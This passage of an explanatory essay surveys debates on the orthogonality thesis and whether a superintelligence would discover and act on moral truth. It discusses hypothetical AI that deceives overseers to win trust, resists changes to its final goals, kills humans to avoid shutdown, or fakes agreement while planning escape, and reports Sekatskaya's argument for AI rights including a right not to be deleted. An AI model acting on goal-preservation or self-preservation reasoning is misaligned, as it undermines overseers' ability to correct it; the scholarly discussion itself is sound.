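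This is a good argument. It is the same as the factory planner example, except that the two parts are in separate systems. It assumes that the Oracle answers honestly no matter who asks. If the only way to make a superhuman predictor were to make a mind with strong moral views, that mind might mislead the paperclip-maker. Armstrong also describes an arrangement in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence and makes it serve their goal, but he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence could trick any committee.

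Armstrong writes that his results cannot "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though they make it more likely. For those agents he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. He thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that making a system intelligent will not by itself make its goals good.

### Three claims with one name

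People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength:

- Possibility: for nearly any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it.
- No extra difficulty: such an agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. Yudkowsky calls this the strong form.
- Independence: among the systems people actually build, knowing how intelligent a system is tells you nothing about its goals.

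The size of the space of minds supports only the claim of possibility, and only weakly. Yudkowsky imagines all the minds that a million bits could describe. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. But someone could argue in the same way that some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier copy of the same article with readers' comments, raises this objection and accepts most of it. A mind that believed this might exist and still be weak or badly hampered. To a sceptic, the argument from numbers alone allows that a paperclip maximiser might have similar handicaps, and Arbital calls this the "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

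Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would still remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to better factories. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a mind that makes paperclips because it wants them should plan any worse than people who are paid to make them. The strong form would be false if such a mind had to have limited intelligence to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. It doesn't cover impossible tasks, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which we couldn't do for payment either.

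*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who desperately needed to sell cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them, even if they found cubes boring. Whatever machinery does that work could, in another mind, control the actions directly. Such a mind might get top marks in a written ethics exam, since it could work out which action is the most moral, but it wouldn't use the answer to decide what to do.

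This is a much better argument than counting minds, because it explains why the odd goal need not be a handicap. Wanting cubes is unlike believing that 2 + 2 = 5, because it doesn't make a mind worse at arithmetic or at building bridges. Nor does the mind need a love of knowledge or a fear of death, since research and survival help it make cubes, which is instrumental convergence again. The inference from people to machines is doubtful, though, because people who work for money still have curiosity, pride and boredom, and some of these may help them think. Yudkowsky would reply that a clever enough cube-maker would notice when exploring was useful and explore, but he assumes that it could do this as efficiently as a mind that enjoys exploring.

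The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar doubt in the comments on Arbital, where Yudkowsky had put 99% confidence in the thesis. Yudkowsky explained that he meant that, with equal resources, a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent, and about as advanced in its technology. Christiano had assumed that the gap in efficiency would have to shrink towards zero as the systems became more sophisticated, and thought 99% was "clearly crazy" on that reading. Even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, he would call it no more than "very likely". One of his worries was that systems which simply want to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage over others. He also thought that if some goals did turn out to be unworkable, human values were more likely to be among them than making paperclips, so the failure of the thesis need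 not be good news.

None of these arguments supports the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Suppose laboratories have built 100 systems, 50 weak and 50 strong. Of the weak ones, 25 aim to cure patients and 25 to make paperclips. Of the strong ones, 49 aim to cure patients and one to make paperclips. Every combination exists, and perhaps none was harder to design than the others, but intelligence and goals are far from independent. A system picked at random has a 74% chance of aiming to cure patients, while a strong system picked at random has a 98% chance. The explanation might be mundane, for instance that hospitals have more money to spend on computers than paperclip manufacturers do.

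Even if intelligence and goals were independent, that wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. If 90% of weak systems and 90% of strong ones had good goals, the two would be independent and most systems would be fine. A prediction of disaster also needs a claim about which goals are common, such as that building an AI is like drawing a goal at random from an enormous space. Armstrong gives some evidence about actual minds by listing famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. He says only that these examples "hint" at a weak link between intelligence and ethics. Because he picked the names himself and they are all human, they show that high intelligence can occur with good or bad character, but not how often each combination occurs.

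### Do defenders slide from one claim to another?

Critics have complained for years that defenders of the orthogonality thesis prove a modest claim and then use a more ambitious one. Geraschenko (2016) worried that the version people could defend was "true-but-useless", that the version they needed was "useful-but-implausible", and that they might switch between the two without noticing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (Cooper, 2022) calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone advances a strong claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged. The weaker claim here is that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence, and the stronger one is that real AI will quite probably be unfriendly. Cooper blames misleading language in the two founding papers, Bostrom's and Armstrong's, for encouraging the confusion.

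The wording of the orthogonality thesis invites readers to mistake it for a claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and "freely vary" also suggests independence. Armstrong says that he won't try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamic sense, but readers could easily take his phrase "extremely little constraint" to mean that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any goal. One commenter on the online post *orthogonality is expensive* correctly states the thesis as the claim that, for any goal, there is a possible AI that would try to carry it out. The commenter adds that people who argue that doom is likely mean something stronger, that a typical human-made AI won't have recognisably human values.

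Defenders of the thesis answer that it was only ever about possible designs. Yudkowsky calls it a statement about computer science that implies nothing about whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip-maker. He uses it to argue that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and make a mistake, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead. *If Anyone Builds It* also says explicitly that the thesis doesn't imply anything about how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal. The book does argue that present training methods tend to produce strange and unintended preferences, but it makes that argument separately and says it has nothing to do with orthogonality.

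On the texts, the defenders are mostly right. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky all say somewhere that they are talking about what could exist, and a reader who comes away believing in independence has missed it. But the complaint is also about how people use the thesis in argument, and there it has some force. If someone predicts that AI will probably turn out well because its makers will work hard on it, "orthogonality" is no answer, since that prediction doesn't depend on intelligence producing good values. Critics can slide as well, as when they attack the thesis as an absolute separation and then treat the modest claim as refuted. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, avoids this by granting what it calls logical orthogonality, the mere existence of a possible paperclip genius. It denies only that petty goals are the plausible outcome of real training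 and competition. (The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different charge, that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the argument for AI risk.)

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the orthogonality thesis trivial, false or confused, depending on the version. The online post *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* responds that Yudkowsky himself once argued that people should hurry to build a superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. He gave that up partly because of his own reasoning about orthogonality, so the thesis was useful to at least one intelligent person. A commenter under the post replied that the thesis is still compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1. Both have a point, since the thesis rebuts the argument that a machine will be good because it is intelligent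 but doesn't establish how likely bad goals are.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the orthogonality thesis as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. If most possible final goals would also give an agent some reason to seek power, the paper suggests that before releasing a system, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that it won't do so. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction that the system will seek power.

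Arbital's "implementation dependence" claim falls between claims about which designs are possible and claims about how often each will occur. It holds that the methods people could realistically use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both systems that share our values and systems that don't. Arbital describes this as the core of the case for working on AI values, because the work would be pointless if every usable method led to the same goals. Armstrong's arguments about what we could build come closest to supporting the claim, but they rely on brain copies, built-in gunmen and Oracles. They don't show what range of goals a laboratory can get by training a neural network on text and rewards, which has to be found by experimenting on the networks themselves.

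## Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truth and act on it

If there are facts about right and wrong, the details of training might matter much less, because a superintelligence could discover those facts as it would discover facts about chemistry, and then act on them whatever its makers had intended. Armstrong wrote his defence of the orthogonality thesis in response to this hope. He describes it as an instinct that such a smart AI would work out the right morality and all would be well, and he wanted people who share it to argue for the idea instead of treating it as the default.

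### The argument in four premises

The mathematician Olle Häggström considered an argument of this kind in a paper that appeared online in 2018. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in Bostrom's account of machine motives from four directions, one of which was moral realism. The philosopher Leonard Dung later set out the argument in order to answer it. As Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, presents it, it combines moral realism with the claim that moral truths are knowable and with motivational internalism. With one further step made explicit, it runs:

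1. There are moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act to be right will want, at least somewhat, to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would prevail over any others.

It follows that a superintelligence would do what is right. For example, a machine that runs a hydroelectric dam might be able to generate more power by flooding a village. According to the argument, the machine would work out that doing so is wrong, this judgement would make it want to leave the village alone, and that wish would outweigh its interest in electricity.

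Each premise has opponents.

| Premise | Who denies it | What they think instead |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Moral anti-realists | "Cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval, or reports a custom, or is simply false |
| A superintelligence would know them | Moral sceptics | There may be moral truths, but no method reliably finds them |
| Moral judgement motivates | Externalists | Someone can sincerely think lying wrong and feel no reluctance to lie |
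| The moral motive prevails | Many internalists | The motive is real but can lose to a stronger one |

The premises about moral truth and motivation are hard to hold together. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, a judgement that always motivates people cannot be merely a belief. Some philosophers conclude that "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. This view explains why moral judgements motivate people, but it removes the independent facts that a superintelligence was supposed to discover. A realist can easily treat a moral judgement as an ordinary belief, but people hold many ordinary beliefs without acting on them. For example, most people who never exercise believe that exercise is good for them.

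Häggström called the criticisms of Bostrom's framework "far from conclusive" but recommended caution about predictions based on it.

Even if all four premises are true, people might not like a moral machine. Dung mentions in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, in which case we probably ought not to resist. Anyone who expects moral truth to protect humanity therefore also assumes that moral truth is roughly what we think it is.

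### How many philosophers accept the premises

Dung reports how metaethicists, the philosophers who specialise in what morality is, answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism.

Since 65% of metaethicists accept realism and 41% accept internalism, anywhere from 6% to 41% could accept both. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 27%, but that figure is correct only if realists are exactly as likely as other metaethicists to be internalists.

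Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, and an earlier survey supports this. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, based on the 2009 answers of 931 philosophers, gives a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If the same correlation held among the metaethicists of 2020, the overlap would fall from 27% to roughly 22%. The reduction is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no opinions, or 0.194 × 0.476 × 0.492, which is about 4.5 percentage points. The estimate is crude because it applies a correlation among philosophers in general to specialists eleven years later.

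Opinion has also moved against the argument. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, the results page for this question, compares similar groups of departments in the two surveys. Support for internalism fell from 35% to 30%, while support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, list this among the largest changes in the survey, and it was one of only two questions on which the most popular view changed. (Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered in 2020, a wider group, internalism was still slightly ahead, at 41% to 39%.)

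These percentages measure opinion, not the probability that a superintelligence would be moral. The question about internalism also doesn't separate people who think moral judgement always motivates from those who think it does so only under certain conditions.

### A machine that knows its ethics and doesn't care

Dung accepts the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument, but argues that it would not protect anyone. He reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, which does not predict how learning ethics will affect a mind.

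Dung's reply uses the amoralist, a familiar figure in moral philosophy who understands morality very well but does not care about it. For example, a professor might write excellent papers on the duty to help strangers and give her friends good moral advice, yet step over a man who collapses in front of her and feel nothing. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

Externalists would say the professor judges that she ought to help but has no desire to. Strong internalists cannot accept this, so they deny that her judgement is genuine. They might say that she uses "I ought to help" to mean only that other people call helping obligatory, or that she has never fully mastered the word "ought". Both sides agree about what she writes in her papers, what advice she gives and how she treats the man on the pavement.

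Sincere moral judgements may always motivate the people who make them simply because philosophers don't count other moral judgements as sincere. Similarly, if a swimming club admits only people who have swum the English Channel, every member has swum it, but giving someone a membership card would not help them swim. A superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

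A realist might answer that such a machine does not know the moral truth, and that a mind with such a large gap in its knowledge is not superintelligent. Dung responds that the gap has nothing to do with intelligence. The machine's statements fail to count as moral judgements only because they don't motivate it. It could still predict what a saint would say about any case, and use the prediction to win the saint's trust. On this description, the argument's premise about knowledge fails instead of its premise about motivation, but the machine would still kill everyone to make paperclips.

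This reply does not work against every kind of internalist. One tradition, going back to Plato, holds that seeing what is good changes the person who sees it. That is a claim about cause and effect, so Dung cannot dismiss it as a point about the meaning of "judgement". But a causal claim needs evidence, and people like the professor, if they exist, are evidence against this one. Plato's followers can always say that she has not truly seen the good, but if her indifference is their only ground for saying so, they have turned the causal claim back into a rule about what counts as seeing the good.

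Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, which says that a moral judgement motivates a person who meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence may well not be psychologically normal, because that standard comes from human beings. "Practically rational" is ambiguous. If it only means choosing effective means to one's ends, the paperclip maximiser is practically rational, but the professor might be too. If it includes responding to moral reasons, conditional internalism is more plausible, but we cannot then assume that a superintelligence would be practically rational.

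Bostrom's point that a strong enough desire can outweigh a moral motive applies here too. A superintelligence might be somewhat reluctant to flood the village but have a much stronger desire for electricity.

### A version that only claims a tendency

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online post, avoids some of these difficulties by claiming only that superintelligent agents would very likely be moral. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, that moral facts are part of reality, and that intelligent agents therefore tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that an act is wrong is a good reason not to do it and tends to discourage people from doing it, so superintelligent agents would probably have goals that fit their mostly true moral beliefs. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is still possible, but disputes Armstrong's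 stronger claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals.

This argument is better than the strict one because an occasional wicked genius doesn't refute it. However, it is hard to reach "very likely" by combining several tendencies. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence forms true moral beliefs, an 80% chance that these beliefs then give it some motivation, and an 80% chance that this motivation then prevails. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a commenter under the post raises the same general objection, that the conclusion claims a degree of likelihood when each step shows only which way a tendency runs.

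As Bostrom argued, a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have true moral beliefs. It would probably still need to know what humans believe about morality, because this helps predict what they do. Another commenter points out that believing there is an objectively privileged system in which an act is wrong is very different from believing that the act is wrong. Similarly, an atheist can know what a religion forbids without believing that those acts are wrong.

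### Whether learning ethics is part of becoming intelligent

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect morality and intelligence to go together. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to what matters ethically. If ethics and intelligence develop together, removing the ethics might seriously damage the intelligence, whereas someone could remove ethics that engineers had added to a finished system without making it any less intelligent.

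Part of Railton's evidence is research in which psychopaths show serious deficits in attention and impulse control, unlike the cool and brilliant planners of popular stories. They also misjudge how badly things are likely to turn out for themselves and others, which makes it hard for them to keep to long-term plans. Manipulative people without these deficits can do well, but Railton thinks they do so by exploiting communities they could not have built. Human intelligence depends heavily on such communities. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each car used its own to gain an advantage over the others.

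Railton also draws on child development. By about nine months, infants can work out what other people are trying to do, and they gradually learn that others may want and believe different things. They need this knowledge because adults are the most important part of their surroundings. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it causes harm or is unfair. Railton compares this development to learning a language. Computer systems can pick up grammar from large amounts of text without anyone programming the rules, so they might pick up the ethical structure of situations in a similar way.

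Dung replies that Railton's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, because Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral. But if Railton is right, moral machines would be the normal result, and the thesis would matter much less. Dung therefore also argues that understanding morality is different from caring about it, and that a paperclip maximiser has no motive to act on its answers to moral questions, however good they are.

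Railton writes in his chapter that an artificial system could empathise, in the relevant sense, if it learned to model other people's inner states and also gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. The evidence about infants gives a reason to expect the modelling, because anyone who deals with people needs to predict them. But modelling people doesn't require caring about them, since a confidence trickster models his victims very well and gives their goals no weight.

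Still, Dung dismisses Railton a little too quickly. Railton writes about *responding* to ethical features as well as understanding them, and the psychopathy research suggests that people who don't respond to them may think less well in other ways. This is close to what Dung says a critic must show, namely that certain abilities can't be learned without certain final goals.

But evidence about humans only weakly supports that conclusion. A single unusual feature of a psychopath's brain might cause both the indifference to others and the poor impulse control. If so, a machine could have the indifference without the poor impulse control. Sharing knowledge also does not require kindness. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would have reason to share their data because they all have the same goal.

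Dung also points out that in reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collects points. He admits that nobody knows whether all of a superintelligence's abilities could come from such arbitrary rewards, so Railton's suggestion isn't ruled out.

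In a blog summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception. Most of the outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong. But the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, so many of those who left had little choice. And scientists who already cared about other people needed only to see clearly how the regime was treating them. Their example suggests that intelligence can help decent people recognise evil, but it doesn't show that intelligence would create concern for others in a mind that starts with none.

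### Whether a clever enough mind would give up paperclips

Many realists will still find the paperclip maximiser implausible. The machine is supposed to understand human moral philosophy better than any human, because it needs to deceive people, yet it never applies this understanding to its own goal. We can also imagine a brilliant astronomer who thinks the earth is flat, but nobody expects to meet one, because someone who reasons that well would notice the mistake. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Realists who regard him as irrational tend to think that a clearer mind would see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is. They expect a superintelligence to see, in the same way, that suffering matters and that a universe full of paperclips is not worth having.

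The usual reply is that no argument would move every possible mind to act, because a machine's response to an argument depends on how the machine works. A paperclip-making machine could check each step of the best possible argument against making paperclips, mark every step as valid, and still order more wire. The argument cannot by itself change the part of the machine that places the orders.

Moral realists can reply that moral truths might be objective even if some possible minds ignore them. We can also imagine a machine that checks a proof in arithmetic, marks it as valid, and goes on adding wrongly, but nobody would conclude from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Realists need only claim that the minds we are likely to build will not ignore moral truths.

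The answer succeeds as a defence of moral realism, but it doesn't make the machine any more likely to change its goal. A machine that adds up wrongly will build bridges that collapse, so its makers will notice and correct it. Indifference to ethics won't make a bridge collapse, unless something like Railton's root connection exists. The flat-earth astronomer's belief also conflicts with photographs, shipping routes and much else an astronomer knows. A desire for paperclips predicts nothing, so no observation could conflict with it, and a mind checking its beliefs for contradictions would not find one there.

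The two sides disagree here about what reasoning is. Some realists think it includes directly grasping that certain things are worth pursuing, so a mind that couldn't do this would lack part of reason. They may be right, but Bostrom's narrower notion of intelligence leaves this ability out, and whether a powerful machine would have it depends on how engineers build and train it. If many capable systems with very different histories came to share moral views, that would be some evidence for the realists. Agreement among systems that had all learned from the same human writing would be much weaker evidence.

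### Natural alignment

Some recent writers hope that AI systems would come to share our values if people allowed them to develop as agents. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya calls this natural alignment, and contrasts it with controlling AI systems by threatening to retrain or delete them. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) describes two ways natural alignment could happen.

Sekatskaya considers a scenario in which moral realism is true and AI systems discover the same moral truths as we do. She compares this with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result from a correct proof, and thinks it gives "a decent chance" of agreement. But she says that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, and that free agents deserve praise and blame because they can break moral rules. She therefore does not assume that the moral motive would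 prevail, and without that assumption, moral realism does not guarantee that an AI would behave well. The comparison with mathematics has a similar limit, since any mind that follows a proof about triangles should accept the conclusion but need not care about triangles.

AI systems might also arrive at something like our morality because it helps them live together. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar streamlined bodies independently because both had to move through water. Sekatskaya suggests that any intelligent social beings would similarly adopt certain norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. This is plausible, but a society of AIs could follow such a rule strictly without counting humans as members of the group. Sekatskaya's argument depends on cooperation continuing to benefit both sides.

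She considers the objection that a superintelligence could delete its moral sense, and answers it with a thought experiment. Suppose someone invents a "Psychopathy Pill" that makes people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. People with a moral sense would refuse it, even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment. An AI that wholeheartedly identified with humane values would likewise refuse to delete those values.

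The thought experiment is a convincing reason to expect a mind that already cares about others to keep caring, but it doesn't show that intelligence would make a mind start to care. A paperclip maximiser offered a pill that would make it love babies would refuse for much the same reason. A humane AI would first have to get its values from somewhere, and Sekatskaya's answer is that AI systems absorb some of our moral outlook from human writing and further training, and so would start out valuing some of what we value. This may well be true, but then the values come from the training, and the outcome depends on how well the training works.

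Sekatskaya adds that natural alignment would fail if people kept coercing AI systems, because the systems would pretend to agree while planning to escape. She therefore proposes giving suitable systems legal rights, including a right not to be deleted. This might remove a reason for conflict in an AI that resented its treatment or feared for its survival. It would do less about a paperclip maximiser, which has no grievance and, if it became powerful enough, would still have a reason to take metal that people use. She argues for a negotiated social contract that doesn't rely on natural alignment and is meant to hold even if AI systems never sincerely adopt our morality.

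Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is more cautious and proposes three conditions for an AI to have an ethics of its own. The system would have to derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Because reasoning and intention are separate conditions, a machine could meet one and not the other. For example, it could conclude that it ought to help someone in need and still not intend to help.

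Lu compares such a system with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose original moves changed how professionals play. People described Deep Blue as following its programmers' rules, but they credited AlphaGo with real insight into the game. However, AlphaGo was original only in how it won. Its designers had given it the goal of winning, and it never came up with a different goal, such as letting a nervous opponent win. An AI could be just as inventive about ethics if it already had the aim of doing what is right.

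### Giving a machine the goal of finding out what is right

Designers could try to supply that aim themselves. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed building an AI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his 2014 book Bostrom discussed a more direct proposal, which was to give the AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is.

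Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call goals of this kind indirect normative targets. The designers choose a standard, such as the true moral theory, and leave the AI to work out what meets it. This approach appeals to people who don't trust their own moral views enough to build them permanently into a powerful machine.

These proposals are consistent with the orthogonality thesis, although they can look like exceptions to it. For example, two equally intelligent machines might each manage a hospital budget that can cover either curing 50 people of a mild rash or saving ten people from a fatal infection. One machine's final goal is to do what is right. It first believes that all cures count equally, so it treats the rashes. After studying the question, it concludes that saving a life matters far more and switches to the infection. The other machine's final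 goal is to cure as many people as possible. It follows the same reasoning and agrees with every step, but keeps treating rashes. Both machines learned the same moral truth, but only the one designed to do what is right acted on it.

A machine with the goal of improving human wellbeing would have to find out what wellbeing is, and it might discover that people need freedom and friendship as well as food. Its inquiry would lead towards ethics because its goal refers to wellbeing, so the example doesn't show that rational inquiry leads there in general, as some people conclude. If training had accidentally given it the goal of raising people's scores on a wellbeing questionnaire, equally careful inquiry might lead it to fill in the questionnaires itself.

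The goal of doing what is right depends on there being moral truths, so the AI needs another instruction to fall back on if there are none. If moral truths do exist, we may not like them. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure matters, in which case the right thing to do might be to turn everything, including us, into whatever material produces the most pleasure. He suggested that the AI could instead do what humanity would want, but only where that is morally permissible.

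Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require moral realism, because it starts from what people want. But people's wishes might still conflict after any amount of reflection. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists, and that humanity's moral record gives little reason to trust its preferences. The proposal relies on knowledge and reflection to improve those preferences, but nobody knows what a well-informed sadist would want. Still, social scientists have established ways to measure preferences, whereas moral concepts are hard to define formally or measure.

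Dale and Saad raise a further problem about how anyone could know moral truths. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Some philosophers think that evolution has affected our moral beliefs in the same way, because it favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true. An AI that learned ethics from human writing would start from those beliefs.

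Dale and Saad argue that telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that turns out to be, does not avoid the problem. Choosing this instruction is itself a moral judgement, so an argument that discredits all our moral judgements discredits the choice too. They consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. A narrower argument might undermine only our belief that humans matter more than other beings. An AI that accepted this narrower argument might still be trying to do what is right, but it would have to decide afresh how much humans matter compared with machines like itself.

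## Whether a mind that can question its goals would change them

A machine might give up its goal without discovering any moral truth, by thinking about the goal and deciding that it isn't worth pursuing, as people do when they leave a career or a political party. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at thinking about anything, including itself. Some philosophers therefore doubt that a paperclip maximiser is possible, since it would have to be intelligent enough to take over the world and yet never seriously question why it makes paperclips.

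### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this doubt into a charge of faulty logic. They reduce the case for fearing superintelligence to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but say the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means something different in each.

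On this view, the premise about control concerns general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether to continue. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games, but they threaten nobody because they can process only the game. In the frightening stories, a chess computer starts to reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and the people who could cut it off.

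Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a chess-playing machine that can widen its view from the board to the power station would stop before wondering whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a program, AlphaGo+++, and list thoughts it might have. Those who fear superintelligence expect the program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They apparently don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that killing all humans has negative utility. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two thoughts but not the others.

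Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that there is a good reason for the line. Calling a thought accessible to a machine could mean that the machine can consider whether it is true, or that the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider everything on the list, since people can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, the utility of killing everyone is exactly zero, and a program that concluded otherwise would be making a mistake.

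This answers the items on the list that rank other things above winning. Some of the other supposedly inaccessible thoughts need no such answer, because a Go program could accept them without changing its goal. One is the prediction that world domination might cause suffering, which any superintelligence would make correctly. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. The program might well agree for the sake of winning at Go, since a rival could exploit circular preferences.

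Müller and Cannon also list four ways in which a general intelligence might fail to improve its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They think all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, and that it would act on any revised goal, because an AI's goal just is what it acts towards. How often it would reflect is open and may depend on its design. His defence relies on the third possibility, that it would reflect but almost never revise its goals.

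The evidence from humans is weaker than it looks because, as Müller and Cannon say themselves, people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A lawyer who gives up her practice to look after her sick father judges her career by her love for him, and she cared about both before she started reflecting. A mind with only one final goal has nothing else to judge it by. Häggström says the nearest human equivalent of a paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. He suspects that human flexibility about goals is partly a symptom of confusion about what we want, but this is too harsh, since someone can have several values and be clear about all of them.

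Part of Müller and Cannon's criticism still holds. A machine too narrow to think about its goal probably couldn't outwit humanity, so nobody can defend the paperclip maximiser by saying it is that narrow. The orthogonality thesis therefore has to hold for minds that can question their goals. It can, if a mind can question a goal and then keep it. Both premises can then be about general intelligence, and the argument is valid. Müller and Cannon allow that they may be wrong, and add that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could still do a great deal of damage if people designed or used it badly.

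### Judging a goal by the goal itself

The reason to expect a mind to keep its present final goals is that it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This gives it an instrumental reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is considering whether to switch to curing patients instead. It expects to make 1,000 paperclips and cure nobody if it keeps its goal, or to make 10 paperclips and cure 500 patients if it switches. It judges the switch by its current goal, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and keeps that goal. The 500 patients don't affect the decision. This reasoning doesn't require stubbornness or attachment to itself, and it would also lead a machine whose only goal was curing patients to refuse a switch to paperclips, since it would compare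 500 cured patients with none.

The reasoning applies only to final goals. A paperclip maximiser would often change its instrumental goals, for instance by dropping a wire supplier when it found a cheaper one. Bostrom thinks that keeping final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself, so a paperclip maximiser could accept the deletion of one copy if another with the same goal carried on. If it survived with a different goal, most of the paperclips it could have made would never be made.

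The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine, built to maximise paperclips, couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some further standard it already had.

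This is a fair point about utility functions, but it makes the claim that final goals are stable very hard to test. Whenever a machine changed its goal on reflection, someone could say that the old goal had never been final. Häggström concedes that the answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. A machine couldn't have one if moral truths motivated every sufficiently intelligent mind. The answer also gives engineers little help. If they built a machine to make paperclips and it created a nature reserve instead, they would hardly care whether its final goal had changed or had been a nature reserve all along.

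### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

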